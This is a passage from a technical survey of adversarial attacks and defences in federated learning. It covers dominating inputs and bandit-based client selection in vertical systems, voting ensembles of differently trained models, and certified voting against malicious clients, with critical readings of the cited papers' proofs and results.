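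## Choosing which participants to corrupt in vertical federated learning

In most of the systems described so far, each client can classify an input on its own. Vertical federated learning divides every input among several participants, and none of them can make a prediction without the others. A malicious participant can therefore spoil a joint prediction by altering its own part of a live input, without needing an attack that transfers from one client's model to another's. The damage can depend heavily on which participants the adversary controls.

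### How participants make a joint prediction

Suppose a bank wants to predict which loan applicants will repay. It knows their incomes and debts, and a retailer knows what the same people buy. Each participant $m$ runs its features $x_m$ through its own bottom model $f_m$ and sends the result, a list of numbers called an embedding, to a server. The server combines the embeddings with a top model $f_0$, which gives a probability for each possible answer:

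$$p = f_0\left(f_1(x_1), f_2(x_2), \dots, f_M(x_M)\right)$$

The purchase records never leave the retailer's computers, but the bank depends on the retailer for every decision. If the retailer sends a false embedding, the bank may approve a loan it should have refused.

In horizontal federated learning, the ordinary kind, clients hold the same features of different people. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2022) point out in *ADI* that each client receives the complete model, so nobody else can interfere with its predictions after training.

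### One participant that overrides the others

Pang and colleagues studied adversarial dominating inputs, with which one participant fixes the joint prediction almost regardless of what the others contribute. An ordinary adversarial example only has to change the prediction for one particular customer. Logistic regression, which adds up the participants' scores and converts the sum into a probability, shows how domination can happen:

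$$P(\text{repays}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_{\text{bank}} + s_{\text{retailer}})}}$$

If the bank's score always lies between −3 and 3, a retailer that raises its own score to 10 makes the total at least 7. The probability is then at least 99.9%, however poor the applicant's finances are.

Pang and colleagues prove that dominating inputs exist in common vertical models, which is unsurprising if a participant can send arbitrarily extreme values. Their experiments are more informative because they limit how far each feature can change, based on how much it normally varies. The table shows the share of one participant's inputs that determined the prediction for at least 95% of the other participant's inputs.

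| Data | Unaltered inputs | Random inputs | Attack with known gradients | Attack with estimated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUS-WIDE (images and text) | 0% | 0% | 43% | 40% |
| Credit (card defaults) | 25% | 53% | 88% | 54% |
| Vehicle | 1% | 11% | 88% | 87% |
| MNIST (halves of digits) | 1% | 0% | 35% | 34% |
| CIFAR-10 (halves of photographs) | 3% | 0% | 99% | 91% |

The attack was clearly effective on four of the five data sets. On Credit, where the model has only two possible answers, the attack with estimated gradients did hardly better than random inputs.

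To estimate the gradients, the attacker used 20 known inputs of the other participant, which it could obtain by conspiring with a few customers. When the attacker knew only the range of the other participant's values, its success rate fell from 34% to 16% on MNIST but stayed at 54% on Credit. Attackers may also have a financial motive, because vertical systems often pay participants according to their contribution. On NUS-WIDE, dominating inputs raised the attacker's estimated share of the payment from 49% to 86%.

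A participant's power depends on how much of the input it holds. When a participant held half of the columns of each MNIST picture, fewer than 1% of its unaltered inputs dominated the prediction. When it held 19 of the 28 columns, 72% did. The attack succeeded less often when the pictures were divided among more participants. Its success rate on MNIST fell from 35% with two participants to 9% with three and 3% with five, although on CIFAR-10 it was still 49% with five.

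Adversarial training raised accuracy on ordinary adversarial examples from below 30% to between 64% and 90%, but dominating inputs worked about as often as before. Fine-tuning the model on known dominating inputs disabled 64% of them on MNIST and 94% on CIFAR-10, but Pang and colleagues doubt that this would prevent new ones. Fine-tuning also gives the honest participants more weight, which they could later abuse.

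In a further test, two of three participants used dominating inputs at the same time without cooperating. One or the other determined 99% of the MNIST predictions, split nearly evenly between them. Such attackers compete for control, whereas a single adversary could coordinate the two parts of the input.

### The choice of clients as a bandit problem

*Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies an adversary who can corrupt only a few clients and has to find out which ones would do the most damage if corrupted. Each corrupted client contributes part of a single input, rather than a separate model as in an ensemble attack.

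This adversary is an outsider who intercepts messages, so "corrupting a client" means controlling the connection between that client and the server. The adversary changes the embeddings within a fixed limit. It doesn't know the models or the other clients' data, but it sees the predictions and can submit the same input up to 2,000 times. Yao and colleagues justify repeated queries by the need to resend lost messages, but a bank is unlikely to need 2,000 attempts for one loan application. The attack's success generally rose with the number of queries allowed.

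They treat the choice of clients as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown odds. The gambler loses money by playing poor machines, but may miss a better machine by settling on one too early. Here each machine is a set of clients the adversary could corrupt. If the adversary can corrupt two of seven clients, there are 21 sets. In each round the adversary picks a set, attacks a batch of inputs and observes what share of the attacks succeeded.

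The cost of learning is called regret. If $\mu^*$ is the average success rate of the best set and $\mu_{k(t)}$ that of the set used in round $t$, the regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^* - \mu_{k(t)}\right)$$

For example, if the best pair has an 80% success rate and the adversary uses a pair with a 30% success rate for ten rounds, its regret is $10 \times 0.5 = 5$.

Thompson sampling, a standard method for such problems, favours sets of participants that have done well but continues to try those that have seldom been tried. Yao and colleagues add a shortlist, so that after a warm-up period the adversary ignores any set whose best result so far is worse than the current leader's average.

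### The regret result and the cost of exploring

If $D$ of the $N$ possible sets are serious contenders, Yao and colleagues' theorem limits the expected regret to

$$D \cdot O(\log T) + (N-D) \cdot O(1)$$

The adversary tries each hopeless set only a limited number of times, however long the attack lasts. It keeps trying the inferior contenders, but less and less often. With plain Thompson sampling, the limit on trials of each hopeless set also keeps growing, though more and more slowly, so the shortlist should help most when there are many sets and few contenders.

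However, the printed proof has a gap. One step bounds the probability that the adversary passes over the best set in a given round, and the inequality it relies on requires that bound to be below 1. The printed bound always exceeds $2(N-1)$, which is 40 for 21 pairs, because two success rates can't differ by more than 1. The theorem may still be true, but this argument doesn't prove it.

Even a corrected version might be uninformative about attacks of realistic length. One term in the proof allows $4N/\Delta^2$ trials of a hopeless set whose success rate is $\Delta$ below the best. With $N = 21$ pairs and $\Delta$ equal to 10 percentage points, that is 8,400 rounds. In a run on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the adversary settled on the best pair after about 140 rounds.

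The warm-up also requires many inputs and queries. Yao and colleagues recommend two to five rounds per set. Their 80 warm-up rounds on FashionMNIST, with 128 pictures each, involve 10,240 inputs and up to 20 million queries. For three corrupted clients out of 28 there are 3,276 sets, so by the same rule the warm-up would take at least 6,552 rounds and more than 800,000 inputs. A shorter warm-up, such as 20 rounds for the 21 pairs, could lead the adversary to discard the best pair.

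### Learned, fixed and random choices

The experiments cover six data sets. By default, the adversary can corrupt two clients.

| Data | What each client holds | Clients | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Part of a customer's record | 6 | 15 |
| Real-Sim | A tenth of the features | 10 | 45 |
| FashionMNIST | A strip of the picture | 7 | 21 |
| CIFAR-10 | A strip of the photograph | 8 | 28 |
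| Caltech-7 | One type of visual feature | 6 | 15 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | Some of the sentences | 6 | 15 |

(The main text gives six clients for Credit, but a table in the appendix gives seven.)

With the learned choice of participants, targeted attacks, which aim for a particular answer such as approving a loan, succeeded 38% to 99% of the time, depending on the data set. Untargeted attacks, which only have to move the prediction away from a given answer, succeeded 41% to 99% of the time.

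Yao and colleagues compared this with a random choice in every round, a fixed set chosen at random at the start, and the best fixed set. They plot the results without giving numbers for each strategy, but report a significant gap between the best set and worse ones in every attack. Random choice gave steady but lower success. Plain Thompson sampling and the version with a shortlist both approached the success rate of the best set, but the shortlist version did so faster and more stably. Its advantage grew in tests with 16 and 28 clients.

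The best pair of clients to corrupt isn't always obvious. In the FashionMNIST run it was clients 1 and 7, which hold the left and right edges of the picture if the strips are vertical and in order. The target label was "sneaker", and a sneaker usually extends close to both edges, while trousers and dresses don't, so the edges may be more informative here than they seem. A defender who protected only the clients with the middle strips would have left this pair exposed.

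Bandit methods are unnecessary in many real systems. According to Pang and colleagues, most vertical systems have two participants and the largest have four. Four participants form only six pairs, so an adversary could try them all. Bandit methods matter more for sensor networks, another application Yao and colleagues mention.

### Defences for vertical systems

On FashionMNIST, Yao and colleagues tested three defences:

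- Randomised smoothing adds noise to the embeddings and takes a majority vote over 100 predictions.
- Dropout randomly switches off parts of the top model.
- Manifold projection passes the embeddings through a network trained to reconstruct normal ones, which removes much of the alteration.

Smoothing, dropout and manifold projection all reduced the success of targeted attacks. Against untargeted attacks with a smaller budget, smoothing and dropout had little effect, while manifold projection cut success by 35% to 72%. Manifold projection was the strongest defence but didn't stop every attack.

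These defences make the model harder to fool, but simpler measures may also help under this threat model. If clients sign their messages, an outsider can't alter them unnoticed, although a malicious participant can still sign a false embedding. Limiting repeated queries would make the search slower and less effective.

*On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which a single participant lowered the accuracy of joint predictions by 34% on average. Existing detectors did little better than guessing. The paper's defense recomputes a random sample of the participant's work with the help of a trusted execution environment and compares the results. It detects the attack with 99.99% probability once the participant tampers with more than 5.4% of predictions.

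At the 5.4% threshold, an auditor who checks predictions at random and recognises every false one needs 166 checks to be 99.99% certain of finding one ($1 - 0.946^{166}$). If the retailer falsifies only one prediction in a thousand, the same number of checks has about a 15% chance of catching it. A dishonest participant that helps a few favoured borrowers could therefore go unnoticed for a long time. The audit also compares the data with a stored version, so it wouldn't detect records that were false from the start.

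### Random sets and worst-case sets

Testing a defence against randomly chosen clients can badly underestimate the danger. Suppose attacks through one of 21 pairs of clients succeed 90% of the time and attacks through each of the others succeed 30% of the time. The average over all pairs is about 33%, but an adversary who finds the best pair achieves 90%. A tester who tries ten different pairs at random will miss the best one more than half the time.

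A tester should therefore report the result for the worst set as well as the average. Testing every pair is feasible when there are 21 pairs, or six as in a four-party system. Larger systems need a search like the adversary's, which may miss sets more damaging than the worst one it finds. The worst set can also change with the target label and the defence, so the tester has to repeat the search for each.

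Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, make a similar argument about poisoning in decentralised systems, where clients exchange models with their neighbours in a network instead of using a server. They found that earlier studies placed malicious clients at random, in fixed positions or by ad hoc rules, so a defence may look effective only because the attackers are too far from most honest clients. In their experiments, attacks from carefully chosen positions were consistently highly damaging and remained effective against robust aggregation. *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) likewise uses random placement only as a baseline for attacks that choose positions by centrality or distance.

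### What carries over to horizontal learning

With a central server, a client's position in the network doesn't matter because, as Gabrielli and Tolomei note, a poisoned update that gets past the server reaches every client in the next round, whoever sent it. But clients still differ in the data they hold. In the hospital study by Tertulino and colleagues, the malicious member that ruined a training run was the largest of ten. An evaluator who corrupted a hospital at random would usually pick a smaller one with less influence on the average.

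For evasion, the choice of clients to corrupt hardly matters under FedAvg or FedEM, because every client has all the models the adversary needs. If the system hides the model, the adversary should prefer clients with a lot of data for training a surrogate. If each client trains its own model, clients whose data resemble the victim's are probably the most useful. In those two cases, testing with randomly chosen colluders could make a system look safer than it is, as it can in vertical learning.

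## Defending with a vote among differently built models

A participant in a vertical system can spoil a prediction because nobody else holds its part of the input. If every participant can classify the whole input alone, the system can decide by vote, and the other models outvote a few bad ones. Researchers have used voting against outsiders' adversarial examples and against clients that sabotage training.

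### Why the voters should fail on different inputs

Suppose seven spam filters vote, and a doctored message has to fool at least four of them to get through. If it has a 30% chance of fooling each filter, independently of the others, it gets through only 13% of the time. If the filters all have the same weaknesses, it fools either all of them or none, so it gets through 30% of the time, as it would with a single filter. Each filter also has to be fairly robust on its own. If the message has a 60% chance of fooling each one independently, it gets through 71% of the time.

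Models trained differently should make more independent errors, because their gradients point in different directions and a perturbation aimed at one has little effect on another. *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (Andreina, Zimmer and Karame, 2024) tests how much protection this gives.

### Three to seven nodes with their own data and settings

In their design, three, five or seven participants, called nodes, divide CIFAR-10 or FashionMNIST so that no two train on the same images. Each node chooses its own learning rate, momentum and weight decay, using up to 100 trial runs in each of two tuning rounds. In some set-ups it also draws its own architecture, optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) or schedule for lowering the learning rate. Unlike FedAvg clients, the nodes never merge their weights. Instead, the system averages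 their predicted probabilities and picks the most probable class. Andreina and colleagues compared this design with ordinary ensembles of the same sizes, in which every model trains on the full data set.

The attacker is an outsider who uses several surrogates and either the Common Weakness attack or one of its two variants. The attack can change pixel values by at most 8 out of 255 brightness levels. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for the Common Weakness attack. Robust accuracy here means the share of test photographs whose predicted label the attack does not change.

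| Nodes | Ordinary ensemble, clean / robust | Own tuning only, clean / robust | Own tuning, architecture, optimiser and schedule, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% / 31% | 87% / 59% | 85% / 65% |
| 5 | 94% / 37% | 84% / 69% | 85% / 66% |
| 7 | 94% / 39% | 81% / 73% | 82% / 72% |

The paper's introduction reports that robust accuracy against this attack rises by up to 33.6% and 41.2%, while clean accuracy falls by 1.1% to 13.5%, but it doesn't specify which systems these figures compare. In the paper's table of averages, the largest gain in robust accuracy is 36 percentage points, and clean accuracy falls by 1 to 15 points. Andreina and colleagues call the loss minimal, which is fair for three nodes, but with seven fully varied nodes the error rate on ordinary photographs triples from 6% to 18%.

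Their robust accuracy also differs from adversarial accuracy, because it counts a wrong label that the attack leaves unchanged as a success for the defence. With seven fully varied nodes, 82% of the labels are correct before the attack and 72% stay unchanged, so between 54% and 72% are correct both before and after. For the ordinary ensemble, the range is 33% to 39%. The gain by this stricter measure is still substantial, at least 15 percentage points.

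### Which kind of variety helped

Andreina and colleagues fitted a regression to all their CIFAR-10 results. Independent tuning raised robust accuracy by 34.5 points, and each additional node raised it by 2.9 points. Varying the architecture, the optimiser or the schedule changed it by less than one point, and none of these three effects was statistically significant. This is surprising because research on ensemble attacks treats differences in architecture as an important source of diversity.

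The regression may overstate the effect of tuning. Every independently tuned system also divides the data among its nodes, while every ordinary ensemble trains each model on all the data, so the regression can't separate the effect of tuning from that of dividing the data. With seven nodes, each model trains on about 7,100 photographs instead of 50,000. Training independently tuned models on the full data set would show how much tuning contributes by itself.

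The large effect also appeared only on CIFAR-10, one of the two data sets. On FashionMNIST, ordinary ensembles already had a robust accuracy of about 95%, as estimated from the regression, which left little room for improvement. Independent tuning added a statistically insignificant 0.3 points there.

The gradient measurements support the explanation only loosely. With three, five and seven nodes, the average cosine between the gradients of the fully varied models and those of the attacker's surrogates was 0.028, 0.029 and 0.020, while robust accuracy, averaged over the three attacks, was 66%, 67% and 73%. However, Andreina and colleagues found no clear trend in the cosines across the different kinds of variety. The cosines are also within the range that Liu and colleagues measured between ordinary, separately trained networks.

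The choice of voting rule mattered little. On CIFAR-10, the best and worst rules differed by one to three points in both clean and robust accuracy. Averaging the probabilities did best, followed by weighting each model's vote by its confidence, and then by giving each model one vote. Dividing the data unevenly lowered clean accuracy by about three points and barely changed robustness, but the split was only mildly uneven.

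This defence suits a few organisations with plenty of data better than a large number of phones. With 40 nodes, each would have 1,250 photographs, and when Kim and colleagues had 40 clients train alone on similar amounts, clean accuracy was only 38%. A vote would improve on that, but it wouldn't make up for anything that none of the models had learned.

### When some of the voters belong to the adversary

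A malicious node in this system learns less than a FedAvg client does, because it has only its own model, which is trained on data that nobody else uses and is a poor surrogate for the others. Its vote is much more useful to an attacker than its model. In the example with seven filters, a spammer who controls two of them already has two of the four votes she needs. If her message has a 30% chance of fooling each honest filter, controlling two raises her chance of success from 13% to 47%. Her filters can vote honestly on all other mail and lie only about her own messages, so their records would look normal.

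Averaging did best against outsiders, but it can be weaker than a majority vote when one of the filters is malicious. If six honest filters each give a message a 55% probability of being spam and a malicious seventh gives it 0%, the average is 47% and the message gets through. A majority vote would block it six to one. Averaging can also be the stronger rule, because a few very confident honest filters can raise the average enough to block spam that a majority vote would miss.

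Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Inference*, study this kind of insider. A server sends each query to $n$ clients, which keep their models to themselves and return only probabilities. Up to $f$ of them, fewer than half, may return anything they like, and the culprits may change from one query to the next. An obvious remedy is to replace the average with a trimmed mean. This guarantees the answer that the plain average would have given without corruption, provided that the average's margin between its two most probable classes is at least

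$$2\left(\sqrt{\frac{\kappa n}{n-f}} + \sqrt{\frac{f}{n-f}}\right)\sigma, \qquad \kappa = \frac{6f}{n-2f}\left(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how much the clients' uncorrupted answers differ. With 4 malicious clients out of 17, the factor in front of $\sigma$ is about 5.6. Since a margin can't exceed 1, the guarantee requires $\sigma$ to be below 0.18.

That condition is hard to meet when the input is doctored as well. Suppose 16 of the 17 models would give a message a 95% probability of being spam, but the doctoring has fooled one honest model into giving it 5%. Then $\sigma$ is 0.21 and the guarantee no longer holds. The bound is pessimistic, because if four other clients lied and reported 0%, the trimmed mean would still be 85%. But variety protects a vote because a perturbation that fools some models fails on others, and the resulting disagreement weakens the guarantee.

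Dhasade and colleagues also train a small neural network to combine the answers. In each training step they pick a few clients at random, change their answers to do the most harm, and train the network to give the right label anyway. The network's output does not depend on the order of the clients, which greatly reduces the number of cases it has to learn. When the system is in use, a trimmed mean inside the network limits the effect of extreme answers. The table gives accuracy under the most damaging of six attacks, with 4 of 17 clients malicious.

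| Data | Plain average | Best standard robust rule | Trained network with trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 24.6% | 27.8% | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 39.3% | 44.9% | 49.6% |
| AG-News (news articles) | 54.9% | 55.3% | 77.5% |

These are large improvements for CIFAR-10 and AG-News, although a system that misclassifies half of its photographs is still badly damaged. The server also needs its own labelled data to train the network, and in these tests it set aside 10% of the training data for this. The honest clients always received ordinary inputs, so the results cover clients that vote dishonestly, but not a spammer who both alters the message and controls some of the votes.

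### A majority that a few clients can't overturn

Voting can also provably protect against corrupted training. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) trains many shared models, each with a random subset of the clients, and lets the models vote. A malicious client can affect only the models whose subset includes it. With 1,000 clients, subsets of ten and 20 malicious clients, about 18% of all possible subsets contain an attacker. At worst, all of those models switch from the leading label to the runner-up, so a lead of more than about 37 percentage points is safe. On MNIST, 88% of the test images had the correct label and a safe lead. This share, called certified accuracy, is the lowest accuracy that any attack by that many clients can cause. The guarantee has a small chance of error because the tests estimated the vote from 500 of the roughly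 $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ possible subsets.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FLCert*, add a version with a firm guarantee. The server puts each client into exactly one of $N$ groups by hashing its user ID, a calculation that turns the ID into an effectively random group number. Each group trains its own model with fixed random seeds, so a group without attackers always produces the same model. One malicious client can then spoil at most one vote. If the leading label $y$ has $n_y$ votes and the runner-up $z$ has $n_z$, the result withstands

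$$m^* = \left\lfloor \frac{n_y - (n_z + t)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

malicious clients. Ties go to the label with the lower number, so $t$ is 1 if the runner-up has the lower number and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 21 groups of mail users vote 15 to 6 that a message is spam. The formula gives $\lfloor 9/2 \rfloor = 4$ if "spam" has the lower number and $\lfloor 8/2 \rfloor = 4$ if "not spam" does. Four malicious clients in four different groups can at worst narrow the vote to 11 to 10, but a fifth in another group could reverse it to 10 to 11. The tie rule matters only when the lead is an even number. With 20 groups split 14 to 6, four changed votes produce a tie, so the result withstands four malicious clients if "spam" has the lower number and three if it doesn't.

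The proof also applies when the provider sees only a vote that may already be corrupted. If that vote is 15 to 6 and at most four clients are malicious, the winning label is the one that honest training would have produced, even though the provider doesn't know which clients are malicious.

On MNIST, with 1,000 clients in 500 groups and 100 of the clients malicious, the vote's certified accuracy was 81% when the data were evenly distributed and about 74% when they were uneven. An ordinary FedAvg model has a certified accuracy of zero with even one malicious client, because that client can replace the model. When nobody attacks, FedAvg is more accurate than the vote, because each group's model learns from only a small part of the data.

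### Cheap accounts and the limits of the proof

The guarantee depends on the number of malicious clients, not their share of the population. In the example with 21 groups, a spammer who registers 15 accounts would on average have at least one account in 11 of the groups, a majority, whether the mail service has a thousand users or a million. She can't choose her groups, because IDs are permanent, but she can keep registering until she has accounts in enough groups.

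An attacker who gets a fake account into a group doesn't necessarily control that group. In a service with a million users, each of the 21 groups would have about 48,000 members, and one fake account could do little against robust aggregation. Cao and colleagues allow any aggregation rule within the groups, but their proof assumes that one attacker is enough to control a group. Large groups may therefore be safer in practice than the certificate implies.

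More groups would raise the certified number, but each group would have fewer users and the service would have to run more models. Withstanding $m$ malicious clients requires a lead of at least $2m$ votes, and therefore at least $2m$ groups. If 1% of a million users were malicious, the service would need at least 20,000 groups, averaging at most 50 users each, and would have to run 20,000 models for every message. Certified voting is more practical where an identity check has already limited the attackers to a handful.

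Uneven data makes the vote less reliable too, because a group without any examples of a class will vote wrongly on it even when all its members are honest. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by mixing clients with different data. The server estimates from a first round of training which clients have similar data, then puts one client of every type in each group. In the paper's tests, 100 clients each held only two of the ten classes in MNIST or FashionMNIST. With 50 training images per client on MNIST, mixed groups kept certified accuracy above 80% with up to five malicious clients, while random groups did so with up to two. Accuracy stayed above 60% with up to nine malicious clients for mixed groups and three for random groups. Groups of clients with the same classes had only 27% accuracy before any attack.

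Unlike hashing, mixed grouping depends on the updates that clients send, so a malicious client can manipulate its update to influence which group it joins. In a backdoor attack with 20 groups, ten malicious clients reached ten mixed groups when spread as widely as possible, while hashing placed them in 8.7 groups on average. Mixed grouping resisted the attack better than hashing with six or eight malicious clients, but in some cases did worse with ten or eleven.

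### A certified vote on a doctored message

The certificate protects a prediction from corrupted training even if the prediction is wrong. Suppose the spammer rewrites her advertisement until 13 of the 21 groups' models, all honestly trained, accept it. The vote is then 13 to 8 for "not spam", and the certificate guarantees that no two malicious clients can change the outcome. Certified accuracy measured on ordinary messages would not reveal this problem.

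Grouping also makes extra accounts useful to an attacker who trains honestly. Each account gives her its group's model, so 15 accounts would give her about 11 of the 21 models, enough for an ensemble attack on a majority of the voters. If the provider installs all 21 models on every user's machine, she needs only one account. Either way, the vote by itself only adds the requirement that she fool several models at once, and mixed groups may make that easier by making the models more alike.

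An adversary who combines sabotage with evasion needs less of each. To overturn a correct vote of 15 to 6, she has to change five votes, either by corrupting a group or by fooling its honest model. If her doctored message fools three of the models that voted correctly, two malicious clients in two other groups can change the remaining votes.

A guarantee against both is possible in principle. The provider could count a group's model as correct only if it gives the right answer for every permitted change to the message, which the provider could check with a certification method like the one Zizzo and colleagues used. If 15 of the 21 models are right about the original message but only 12 pass this stricter test, the worst case before any sabotage is a vote of 12 to 9. One malicious client could make it 11 to 10, and a second could overturn it, so the combined guarantee would cover one malicious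 client instead of four. Certification fails for many inputs even on small networks, so the number covered would often be zero.

The newer defences each deal with part of this problem. Dhasade and colleagues handle voters that lie about ordinary inputs, and Nakada and colleagues make the vote more resistant to corrupted training. The backdoor test of the mixed groups altered the input only by adding the fixed trigger that the malicious clients had used in training. Neither study tested adversarial examples aimed at honestly trained models. A fair test would give the same colluders some of the votes, the models sent to their accounts and control over the message, then measure how often the vote is still right.
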